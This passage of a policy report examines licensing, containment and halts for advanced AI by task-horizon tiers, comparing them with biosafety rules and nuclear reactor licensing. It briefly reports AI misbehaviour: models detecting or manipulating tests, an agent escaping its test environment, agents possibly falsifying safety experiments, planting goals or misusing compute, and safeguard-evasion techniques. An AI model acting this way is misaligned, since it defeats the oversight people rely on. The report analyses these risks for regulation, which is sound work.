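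The legal requirements are in a separate scheme, the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run together. It covers several dozen pathogens and toxins, including the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory must register before holding any of them, and the FBI screens everyone who will have access. The laboratory must name a responsible official, write security, biosafety and emergency plans, and report any theft, loss or release immediately. Inspectors can arrive without notice. Registration lasts three years at most, and the government can suspend or revoke it. Some experiments, such as making a covered microbe resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, need approval in advance.

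Under the program's regulations, laboratories should consider the CDC handbook when they write their biosafety plans. The handbook's advice thus gains legal force through a plan tailored to each laboratory, and the CDC can revise the advice without new legislation.

The select-agent list determines whether the law applies, with almost no room for argument, and a risk assessment then determines how to contain the microbe. A task horizon can similarly work tolerably well for deciding whether the law applies. A developer whose system reached eight hours would have to register, file a containment plan and admit inspectors. But the horizon would be a poor basis for deciding what the plan contains, for the same reason that it can't replace the workday rung's safety tests. The plan's contents should depend on the results of those tests and on where the system runs.

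### A halt inside a graded system

In June 2014, staff in a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent anthrax samples that they wrongly believed were dead to less protected laboratories, possibly exposing dozens of workers. Weeks later, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air among mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The halt interrupted 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them resume as exceptions.

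The halt applied to laboratories at every biosafety level. A biosafety level specifies how to do an experiment, but the officials wanted to know whether some experiments were worth doing at all. Legal duties for AI that consisted only of containment conditions would also leave open whether some activities were worth doing.

The government replaced the halt with a review procedure in December 2017, after commissioning a study of risks and benefits and taking advice from its biosecurity board. Before the health department funded work likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, a panel would consider whether the laboratory could do it safely, whether a safer method would answer the same question, and whether the benefits justified the risk.

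The halt was narrow, allowed exceptions and eventually had a procedure for ending it. But it covered only federal money, so a privately funded laboratory could carry on. It also took 38 months to lift, and at the current pace of AI progress, task horizons would double about ten times in that period. The new procedure did not settle the matter for good, since President Trump ordered another pause in funding in May 2025 until officials had written a replacement policy.

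### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic brought graded containment into AI in September 2023 with its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). At each level, containment measures protect a model even if the company only possesses it, and deployment measures govern its use.

- **ASL-1** was for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. It required nothing.
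- **ASL-2** was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving information about bioweapons too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic had to protect the weights against opportunistic thieves, train the model to refuse harmful requests and test for signs of ASL-3.
- **ASL-3** was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy themselves. Non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights, and states should be able to do so only at significant expense. Anthropic would not release the model if expert testers found a risk of catastrophe.
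- **ASL-4 and above** had no definition yet. Anthropic promised to write the ASL-4 tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models outgrew its safeguards.

One of the ASL-3 triggers was close to a task horizon. A model would cross it by succeeding at half of a list of tasks related to self-replication, with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as the benchmark. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that autonomy at this level didn't need ASL-3 safeguards, so crossing the line would instead lead to more testing and faster preparation. This decision is evidence against strict containment in the hour band, but we can infer little from it about a system that can do a week's work.

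Anthropic kept all its models at ASL-2 until May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It could no longer rule out that the model needed the higher level, though it had not established that it did. That month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main route to the harms concerned.

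Anthropic has never activated ASL-4. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each level's tests in advance, and in February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that the fixed levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high either. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, stronger models were available. One company could afford the ASL-3 safeguards alone but might not be able to afford those for higher levels, and the highest grade of protection for model weights would probably need help from national security agencies.

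The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the term ASL only for safeguards already in place on existing models. Anthropic found lists of controls too rigid for future models, and it prefers that a developer make a strong argument that its safeguards are adequate. It recommends this for the whole industry but does not promise to follow it alone. WHO had similarly moved from fixed levels towards reasoning about particular risks. However, a WHO manual leaves governments free to enforce their own rules, whereas Anthropic judges its own argument, with outside reviewers in some cases. Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which arguments are good enough, and in February it planned to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder" of policies that scale with risk.

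A company can also rewrite its own levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on Anthropic's rewrite, points out that the company always had that power, even if outsiders thought its commitments were binding. Late in 2026, Anthropic nevertheless delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). So a developer can pause while its safeguards catch up. But Anthropic chose both the standard and the length of the delay, and a statute would take those choices away from the company.

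### Containment at the workday and week rungs

The table gives one possible version of the duties, drawn partly from Anthropic's controls. The division between rungs is original to this report. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment.

| Control | Workday rung (8 to under 40 hours) | Week rung (40 to under 167 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Security that stops criminal hackers; two people approve any access; limits on outbound data | Security that withstands most state attackers and the developer's own senior staff |
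| Tools and network | A sandbox with a list of permitted tools and sites; no passwords beyond what the task needs | No open internet access by default; permissions and monitoring software out of the system's reach |
| Logging | A complete record of the system's actions, with automated review soon afterwards | Review as the system works, with the power to stop it; logs that no single employee can alter |
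| Human sign-off | Before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and publishing code | Also at set points in long tasks, and before changes to training, security or monitoring code |

**Model weights.** Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 security has more than 100 controls, including approval by two people for access to weights and a list of software that may run on staff computers. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Copying a one-terabyte model takes under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but more than eleven days at one megabyte a second, which gives the security team a good chance to notice.

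RAND, an American research organisation, grades security for model weights from SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers it should stop. The workday column corresponds roughly to SL3, which is meant to keep out non-state hacking groups, and the week column to SL4. Anthropic recommends SL4 only for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or greatly accelerate research, and a week-long horizon on software tasks doesn't prove that a model could do either. A legislator could therefore create a rebuttable presumption that models in the week column need SL4, and let developers with good test results argue for a lower level.

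**Tools and network access.** Limits on an AI agent's tools and network access serve the same purpose as doors and airflow controls in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sandboxes, reviews of code changes and software that blocks dangerous actions as separate controls on the company's internal use, so if one fails, the others may still prevent harm. The most important limit is that an agent cannot edit its own permissions, because the other limits do little if it can.

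**Logging.** Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Reading a log the next morning is good enough when the company can reverse the damage, but much less useful against a stolen model or an attack on another company. A system in the week band could also do days' worth of human work before anyone looked, so the table calls for review during the work in that band.

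Human sign-off should cover only actions that are hard to reverse, and automated monitoring has to handle the rest, because having people check everything would take up too much of the labor that agents save. Suppose an agent finishes a task in eight hours that would take a person 40, and a person needs four hours to check the result. One reviewer can then keep up with two agents, so a company that runs a thousand agents around the clock needs 1,500 reviewers in three shifts.

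These duties would be harder for small companies to meet. Painter mentions frontier AI companies with fewer than 30 employees, and such a company might have to take its whole team off research to reach the required security. Biologists who can't afford a BSL-4 laboratory arrange to work in someone else's, and small AI companies could similarly rent secure computing from a larger provider whose controls inspectors had already approved.

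Open models are a harder problem, because a weight-security duty at the workday rung would in effect ban the open release of any model with an eight-hour horizon. Supporters of open models would have good reason to object, since outside researchers and small companies depend on those weights. A legislator could start the duty at the week rung instead, but would then lose control of every open model below that rung.

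### Where the analogy strains

A pathogen's hazard is fairly stable, and biologists used the fifth edition of the CDC handbook from 2009 until the sixth came out in 2020. But a better scaffold or better prompts can raise a model's horizon, so a containment level based on the horizon at release may be too low a few months later.

In 2023, Anthropic defined an ASL-3 model by what the model could do after further work costing up to 1% of its training budget, including fine-tuning, tools and better prompts. It also wanted a safety margin between the models it had tested and the next level. In October 2024 it dropped the 1% figure and the fixed size of the margin, because the science of evaluation was not good enough to determine how large the margin should be.

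A law could include its own margin. If better tools might multiply a system's horizon *h* by a factor *k*, the week-rung controls would apply once *kh* reached 40 hours. With *k* = 2, they would apply to a system measured at 20 hours, and would cover over two-fifths of the workday band on a logarithmic scale. Nobody has a reliable value for *k*, so it would also be wise to require a new measurement whenever a developer releases a substantially better scaffold.

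Training a model is more like gain-of-function research than ordinary laboratory work, because the work itself creates the hazard. A developer has to choose its security before it knows how capable the new model will be, just as reviewers of a gain-of-function proposal have to judge a virus that doesn't exist yet. The right level of containment for a model's first weeks therefore depends on a forecast. When the forecast is uncertain, the developer should start at the higher level and relax the controls after testing, much as a laboratory treats a sample as live until it has shown that the sample is dead. The anthrax incident happened because controls were relaxed too soon, and the sixth edition of the handbook added an appendix on inactivating microbes and verifying the result.

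Microbes also can't detect tests, whereas Anthropic warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating them. A developer therefore has to test its controls against a system that might be trying to get around them. Painter expects developers to rely increasingly on such controls, because it is getting harder to show that a model is incapable of causing harm.

The biggest difference from biosafety is that a BSL-4 laboratory keeps its viruses inside, while an AI developer sells access to its model, and customers connect it to their own files, accounts and machines. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards include filters that block long chains of help with weapons, but they don't try to block every dangerous fact. A developer's sandbox offers no protection once a customer has given the agent a company credit card and permission to publish code. The limits on tools and the sign-off duties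 would therefore have to bind whoever runs the agent, and at the workday band that could mean thousands of businesses that have never dealt with an AI regulator.

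## Licences at each stage, on the model of nuclear plants

A developer that only has to meet containment conditions can continue once it meets them, but a licensed developer must also wait for a regulator's approval. On the illustrative ladder, licensing begins at the week band, which starts at 40 hours.

The argument for requiring permission before release is that some harms can't be undone. A recall doesn't help once a customer has used a weapon design, an agent has copied itself to a stranger's computer, or people have downloaded a model's weights. A licence requirement also holds back a release while the evidence is unclear, as it often is with a new model, whereas a disclosure rule lets the release go ahead unless the regulator finds grounds to stop it.

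A licensing review delays harmless systems as well as dangerous ones, and the delay costs money. Suppose that a fraction *p* of applicants have a dangerous system, that releasing one would do harm *H*, and that the review catches a fraction *q* of the dangerous systems. If the review takes *T* months and each month of delay costs *v*, licensing is worthwhile when pqH > vT, or p > vT/(qH). (This ignores the loss when the regulator refuses a safe system by mistake.) As an invented example, suppose that delay costs $1 billion a month, *H* is $1 trillion, and the review catches half of the dangerous systems. A three-month review is then worthwhile if at least about one applicant in 170 has a dangerous system, while a three-year review is worthwhile only if about one in 14 does. Licensing therefore works best when the review is both quick and good at finding danger, which American nuclear regulators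 have been trying to achieve since the 1950s.

### How the United States licenses a reactor

Most American reactors now running went through a two-step process, Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the steps:

1. The company applies for a construction permit. Its safety analysis report gives the design criteria, data about the site, and an account of hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent them or limit the damage.
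2. NRC staff review the site, the design, the plant's expected response to accidents, the company's technical qualifications and the emergency plans. They also assess the environmental impact.
3. An independent committee of reactor safety experts reviews the application and advises the Commission.
4. A board of one lawyer and two technical experts holds a public hearing, which the law requires before any construction permit.
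5. The company builds the plant and applies for an operating licence. Its final safety analysis report describes the finished design and the operating and emergency procedures. The staff and the committee review the plant again, and people with an interest can ask for another hearing.

A company could therefore spend years building a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. According to NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade association, the NRC created an alternative because of this risk. Under Part 52, which dates from 1989, one combined licence covers construction and, with conditions, operation. The application lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company will carry out and the criteria the plant must meet. The finished plant can operate only after the Commission has checked that the company did the tests and met the criteria. Anyone who wants a hearing at this stage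 has to show that the plant has missed or will miss a criterion.

AI regulation could usefully borrow the idea of settling what counts as safe before the expensive work begins. A developer and its regulator could agree on tests and pass marks before a training run, so that afterwards they would only need to dispute the results. Part 52 also lets a company get a site approved for 10 to 20 years, or a standard design certified for 15, and rely on that approval in later applications without reopening the same questions.

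Settling things early is a problem when designs keep changing. Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan* reports that at the first plants under the combined licence, Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, designers and customers were collecting changes even before the NRC had approved the certified design. This would be a bigger problem for AI models, which change much faster than reactors do.

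The NRC (2026) issued Part 53 in March as its first new framework for licensing reactors since 1989, and Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) gives 29 April as the date it took effect. Part 53 is optional. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Parts 50 and 52 remain available and that Part 53 is less prescriptive. Part 50 assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other designs had to seek exemptions. An AI statute that specified controls for today's language models could soon leave developers of other systems in the same position. It would stay workable for longer if it set the result that a control must achieve and let the developer choose the method. Part 53 is too new for anyone to know whether it speeds up licensing.

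### Raising the power in steps

Some countries grant one licence for a nuclear plant's whole life and others grant a series, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Licensing Process for the Construction, Commissioning and Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*. The agency sets international safety standards, and the January 2026 draft of its *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations*, a revision of its 2010 guide, has six stages: siting, design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. A regulator can set hold points between or within stages, and work may not continue past one until the regulator agrees.

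Commissioning, the start-up of a nuclear plant, is the closest parallel to an AI system moving up through the horizon bands. Staff first test the equipment and the containment building without nuclear fuel. Then they load the fuel and run more tests before starting a sustained chain reaction. After that, they run the reactor at low power and raise the power in steps. The IAEA recommends considering hold points at the steps that matter most for safety. Before approving fuel loading, the first chain reaction or a rise in power, the regulator should finish reviewing the plant as built, the earlier test results, the staffing and the emergency arrangements.

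An AI regulator could treat the task horizon much as a nuclear regulator treats reactor power. The week band covers about two doublings, so hold points at 40 and 80 hours would allow two reviews before a system approached the 167-hour line. Before training, the developer would file the horizon it expected. If a partly trained model tested far above that figure, the developer would stop training until it could explain the gap. Gaps are likely, because horizons grew faster in 2026 than METR's forecasters expected.

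However, a developer can't easily remove a skill from a model the way operators can turn a reactor's power back down. The developer can raise or lower the model's exposure, which includes the number of copies running, the tools they can use, how long they work without a check, and the number of customers. A licence would work better if it allowed exposure to rise in steps and set the number of steps by the system's task horizon.

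### Changes that need no new approval

A nuclear plant's owner makes more changes over the decades than the NRC could review. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*) lets the owner make a change without the NRC's approval unless it would alter the technical specifications in the licence or meet any of eight criteria. The table groups the eight criteria and suggests an AI counterpart for each group.

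| A plant needs approval first if a change would | Counterpart for a licensed AI system |
|---|---|
| Make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent or more harmful | An update that makes the model more helpful to someone planning a cyberattack |
| Make safety equipment more than minimally likelier to malfunction, or a malfunction more harmful | A cheaper monitoring program that misses more bad behaviour |
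| Allow a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result | Letting the agent make payments or start copies of itself |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Raising the limit on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights |
| Depart from the method of evaluation in the safety report | Replacing the tests that the developer used in its application |

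When a change meets none of the criteria for requiring NRC approval, the owner writes an evaluation explaining why and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

A similar rule would work well for agent software. Suppose a developer improves a licensed agent's memory for long projects, and its horizon rises from 45 hours to 90 with no change to the model. The EU's compute test for modified models would not cover this change, but a rule like section 50.59 would, because it is based on how a change affects the safety case. The developer could still fix bugs, redesign the interface or move to faster chips without asking for approval.

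An AI version of Section 50.59 would need two changes. At the current rate of progress, horizons grow about a hundredfold in 24 months, so developers would have to report monthly. The rule should also compare every update with the version that the regulator approved. Section 50.59 measures each change against a safety report that already includes earlier changes, so small increases can add up. Ten updates that each lengthened a horizon by 10% might all look minor, but together they would multiply it by 2.6.

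The owner also classifies its own changes, so it has an obvious temptation to understate them. The IAEA therefore wants the regulator to inspect regularly how licensees classify changes. The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would give owners more latitude by letting them use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase in risk is minimal. Nuclear engineers can do this because they have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have no comparable records, so the stricter existing rule suits them better for now.

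### Three licences for AI

ControlAI, an advocacy group that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, has the most concrete proposal for AI licences. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* has three:

- A training licence would cover developers of models above 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Applicants would present detailed plans for reducing risks, with procedures for shutting down a system that proved too dangerous.
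- A compute licence would cover cloud providers and data centres that run above 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An application licence would cover companies that build products on a licensed model. They would declare the product's purpose and sector, and approval would be automatic if the product was substantially similar to a licensed one and no more capable.

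The compute licence would cover quite small facilities. A data centre running at exactly 10^17 operations per second would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the threshold for a training licence. Setting the compute threshold this low makes it harder for a developer to avoid the training licence by spreading a run across several sites. The automatic approval serves roughly the same purpose as section 50.59, but it doesn't specify who decides whether a product is more capable.

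ControlAI wants a regulator outside the Commerce Department, led by commissioners from both parties with staggered terms, and suggests funding it with fees from AI companies. Compute would be the main trigger, but the proposal also refers to "general intelligence benchmarks", and a task horizon could be one of them. In ControlAI's version for other countries, the regulator could revoke the licences and delete the systems of developers who broke certain prohibitions. One prohibition covers AI systems that improve other AI systems. Taken literally, it would stop a developer from using a coding agent to build its next model, so this part of the scheme is closer to a halt than to a licence.

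Some people who want more oversight prefer a lighter system than licensing. Hadfield (2026), a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* for a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, each model's size, the data and tests they had used, and what they knew about its risks, but they would not have to meet any standard. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do for failing to check a worker's right to work. The government could then stop the use of a model quickly by suspending its registration. A licensing scheme could use the same mechanism.

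### The unwritten licence of 2026

The United States has no statute that requires permission to release a model, but in the summer of 2026 the federal government began deciding when some models could be released. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the government could review a model for up to 30 days, focusing on cyberattacks and other national-security concerns. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

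Ten days later Anthropic shut off two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government had ordered it to suspend access by anyone who was not a US national, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government has not published the order, which Anthropic described as an export-control directive responding to reported ways of getting around the models' safeguards. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations, according to Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing*. Both models were back by 1 July.

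OpenAI faced a similar restriction without an order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July the administration cleared a wide release. Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The government sets the standard and decides who gets early access and when the public gets access. On this view, the action against Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer.

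The release of GPT-5.6 looked a little like a step up in power at a nuclear plant. The company started with limited exposure and held there for twelve days before officials let it go further. But outsiders do not know what officials checked during that time or what would have made them refuse. In October, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the framework was still secret. It was unclear which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether companies in the scheme could still share models with foreign governments. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "almost vibes-based" and blamed the lack of preparation and expert staff.

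Critics also question whether the action was lawful and fair. A legal analysis in Lawfare casts doubt on whether using a model remotely counts as an "export". The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the technique for evading Anthropic's safeguards also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. The James Madison Institute, another think tank, worries that a government able to hold back models could demand political concessions, such as changes to a model's answers about federal policy.

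These are good reasons to distrust secret discretion, but they apply less to a licence that Congress has written into law. Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The government could then stop a release, but developers would not need permission in advance. The summer's events suggest that governments will intervene when a model frightens them, whether or not a licensing law exists. If so, the realistic alternative to a written licence is more improvisation. The order may even have helped prepare for a written licence. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order directs the government to build a benchmark for detecting dangerous models, which any mandatory scheme would need.

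### The week rung written out

The company that trained a model would apply for a licence when the model's measured 50% horizon reached 40 hours. If another company's scaffold took an existing model past 40 hours, that company would apply for a licence for its own product. It could rely on the model developer's evidence, as a power company relies on a certified reactor design.

The regulator could base permission to train on the horizon of the developer's previous model. A developer whose best model had reached 20 hours would need permission for its next large training run, since one more doubling would take the horizon past the threshold. A developer with no earlier model would need permission above a compute threshold like ControlAI's. While it waited, it could collect data, run small experiments and prepare its data centre. The NRC similarly allows some site work before a construction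 permit, on condition that the company restores the site if the application fails.

The licence would then have four hold points.

| Hold point | What the developer files | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Expected horizon, security plan, planned tests, and the results that would make it stop | The training run |
| Before regular internal use | Measured horizon, results of tests for dangerous abilities, and evidence that its controls work on this model | Use by named teams, with limits on tools and number of copies |
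| Before limited release | Logs and incidents from internal use, and outside evaluators' findings | Sale to a fixed number of vetted customers |
| Before general release | The record of the limited release, and a tested plan for withdrawing the model | Open sale under the licence conditions |

At each stage the main document would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Like a reactor's safety report, it would list possible accidents, such as someone stealing the weights, a customer using the agent to attack a hospital's computers, or the agent breaking out of its test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July. For each one, the developer would have to show that the system couldn't cause it or that the controls would stop it. The IAEA draft recommends that the applicant have its safety assessment independently verified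 before filing, and an AI regulator could ask for the same.

Testing alone can't establish very low rates of failure, which is a good argument for licensing in stages. If a system does something forbidden in none of *n* independent trials, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 3/*n*. So 300 clean trials in a sandbox show only that the rate is under about 1%, and a popular agent might do a million tasks in a week. A limited release with 30,000 clean tasks would lower the bound to 0.01%. The calculation assumes that later customers give the agent similar tasks, that someone would notice a failure, and that the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test. A regulator would have reason to doubt all of these, but it would still learn far more from the limited release than from the sandbox.

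The conditions would include the week-rung containment controls, a list of approved tools and scaffolds, a limit on the number of copies, deadlines for reporting incidents, and a named executive who is accountable for them. The IAEA draft allows licences to last for a fixed period, for one stage, or indefinitely. A short term, perhaps six months, makes sense for AI, and the licence should lapse sooner if updates double the system's task horizon.

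Suspending a licence needs as much care as granting one. Under the IAEA draft, the regulator can reassess an installation in response to a serious event, a breach of the licence or new technical knowledge, and if necessary halt operations until the operator has shown that they are safe. The operator stays responsible for safety in the meantime. An AI regulator could start by reducing exposure, for example by withdrawing a risky tool, blocking new customers or cutting the number of copies. If that wasn't enough, it would suspend the licence. Business customers' software would check the licence before sending the agent work, as Hadfield suggests for registration, and customers would switch to an older licensed model. The developer would also have to stop using the system internally and keep the weights secure. An urgent suspension could take effect at once, provided the regulator gave written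 reasons within days and a court could review them within weeks.

Suspending a licence would not remove copies of model weights that users had already downloaded, and neither would a recall. The regulator would therefore have to treat approval of an open release as permanent and demand a safety case that still held after users had removed every safeguard. Few systems in the week band are likely to pass. Refusing approval might also raise a free-speech question in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing scheme either way.

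### Delay, cost and the missing safety case

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which promotes advanced reactors, cites NRC estimates of three to four years to review a combined licence application and six to seven for the two-step process under Part 50, even when the application is of high quality. The Alliance wants reviews to take one to three years. An AI model could be obsolete before even these shorter reviews finished.

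Much of what takes time in nuclear licensing, such as earthquake studies and environmental impact statements, has no counterpart in AI. AI reviewers can also rerun a test in days. The federal framework's 30-day limit and the EU Code's 20 business days of testing suggest that a month or two is feasible. Part 52's method would help more than a deadline. A developer could get its data-centre security, monitoring and withdrawal plan approved once, well before the next model existed, and each application would then cover only the new model. The risk is that officials with a short deadline and too few staff approve whatever arrives. In the inequality above, that lowers *T* but also *q*, and the licence may prevent no more harm than a disclosure rule.

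The cost of licensing is harder to judge from the nuclear record. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* (2009) counts 126 operating licences granted in five decades and about 100 more plants that began the process and never finished. It attributes those failures to "various reasons", so the count doesn't show that licensing caused them. The NRC's 2026 proposal is better evidence that requirements accumulate, since the agency expects its changes to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting. But the agency wrote the proposal to carry out an executive order on speeding up licensing, which may have influenced the estimate.

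Licensing also tends to favour large companies. OpenAI can afford a compliance department, but a small company would have to write its application on top of meeting the containment controls. A regulator funded by fees from a few big companies may also come to share their views. Setting the trigger at 40 hours helps, because in late 2026 it covers only a handful of developers. Fees could also rise with revenue. A shorter review for systems no more capable than a licensed one would help latecomers, although two systems with the same horizon can behave quite differently. Applications for nuclear plants also go through an antitrust review, and an AI law could require the same.

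The most serious objection is that nobody knows what a good safety case for a week-band system looks like. Engineers can calculate how a reactor will respond to a broken pipe, but Hadfield notes that scientists don't understand how or why large AI models work, or know which abilities will appear as they grow. Without that knowledge, a regulator may approve every system because it can't prove danger, or refuse them all because no one can show they are safe.

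ControlAI would prohibit building or deploying any system without a robust safety case covering its dangerous abilities, even if that means no one can build it. A more moderate reply is that the developer only has to justify a particular use. It may be impossible to show that a model is safe in general but possible to show that 500 monitored copies, with no internet access and a few vetted customers, are unlikely to do much harm. This seems to be the best argument for a staged licence, and it is strongest for models that stay on the developer's servers. It gets weaker at each hold point, because every approval removes some of the limits that made the previous safety case believable, and it is most likely to fail at general release. If the regulator refused every application for general release, it would in effect ban the public sale of week-band systems without any legislature having voted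 for a ban.

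## A halt at a fixed horizon

A halt stops all work past a fixed task horizon, whatever a developer can show about its particular system. Refusing a licence stops only one model, and the developer can reapply with better evidence. As long as nobody knows what a good safety case looks like, officials who judge applications one at a time will feel pressure to approve something. If the legislature has set the limit in advance, they have much less room to give in to that pressure.

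The most concrete proposal comes from a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. It calls for a halt when METR's 50% horizon crosses two months, with an independent body deciding whether a system has crossed that line. At 167 working hours per month, two months is 334 hours, one doubling above the halt on the illustrative ladder.

### Where the two months come from

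The two-month figure is the post's guess at about how long a good researcher, working without AI, needs to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, will accept. A system that could do that much work could produce whole AI research papers. The post concedes that two months is "somewhat arbitrary" and may be too permissive, but it defends committing to some definite number before anyone reaches it.

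The post proposes the two-month line as a fix for OpenAI's existing stopping line. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up research so much that a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

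The post argues that this threshold comes too late. If "several months" means six, and research jumps to five times normal speed and stays there, those months contain two and a half years of normal progress, which the post rounds to about three. In practice the speed would climb gradually, so more progress would accumulate before the six months began. The research-scientist test isn't any earlier, because a system that already beats the best human researchers has passed the point where a halt would be most useful.

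The threshold is also very hard to measure. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how to decide whether two improvements are equivalent. The post points out that even for the best-measured trend of this kind, the rate at which pre-training algorithms become more efficient, the research group Epoch AI's estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A fivefold speed-up over a few months could be hard to distinguish from noise.

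An escape clause also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to say so publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but it judges the last one itself. A law that bound every developer would remove most of the reason for such a clause, at least among companies under the same law.

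These criticisms seem mostly right, but the complaint about measurement also applies to the proposed replacement, because a test that could distinguish a one-month horizon from a two-month one would need many tasks that take people months.

### Less than a year away

The post expected "roughly, hopefully, two years to prepare", with horizons doubling about every 3.5 months. The wait is now about eleven months, because going from 40 hours to 334 takes about 3.1 doublings (log₂(334/40)) at 3.6 months each. That puts the line in October 2027. The wait would be about 13 months with METR's slower estimate of 131 days per doubling, and about nine with the faster one of 89 days. The illustrative ladder's halt at 167 hours is 2.1 doublings away, around July 2027.

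The post's estimate of two years was already too long in the spring of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and getting from there to 334 hours takes 4.8 doublings, or 17 months at 3.5 months each. The post may have counted every hour of the day. Two calendar months contain about 1,460 hours, and reaching that from 12 hours takes 6.9 doublings, or almost exactly two years. This is a guess, but a legislator could easily make the same mistake, which would delay the halt by more than seven months. A bill should specify "334 hours of human working time" and avoid the word "month".

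A halt at 334 hours would still allow very capable systems. If success falls with task length as gradually as it did in METR's 2025 data, a system at that limit would finish about 86% of week-long tasks and about 18% of tasks that take a person a year.

### Why the line is about AI research

Most proposals for a halt are about AI systems that do AI research, rather than weapons or cyberattacks. When a model is good at cyberattacks, its developer can add filters or withdraw it, and the danger stays roughly the same in the meantime. But a model that is good at AI research can be used to build a better researcher (recursive self-improvement). Every other danger then arrives sooner, and people have less time to write filters and laws for each one.

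Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that AI agents doing most of a company's research might plant dangerous goals in training data, falsify safety experiments, or use the company's computers for unauthorised projects. Governments might not learn of a new ability until it was already in use, and a stolen model might go on improving itself.

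OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, and is weak evidence of how many researchers they could replace. People still set the priorities, and over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

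OpenAI wants to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. By the arithmetic above, a halt at a two-month horizon would take effect about five months earlier.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

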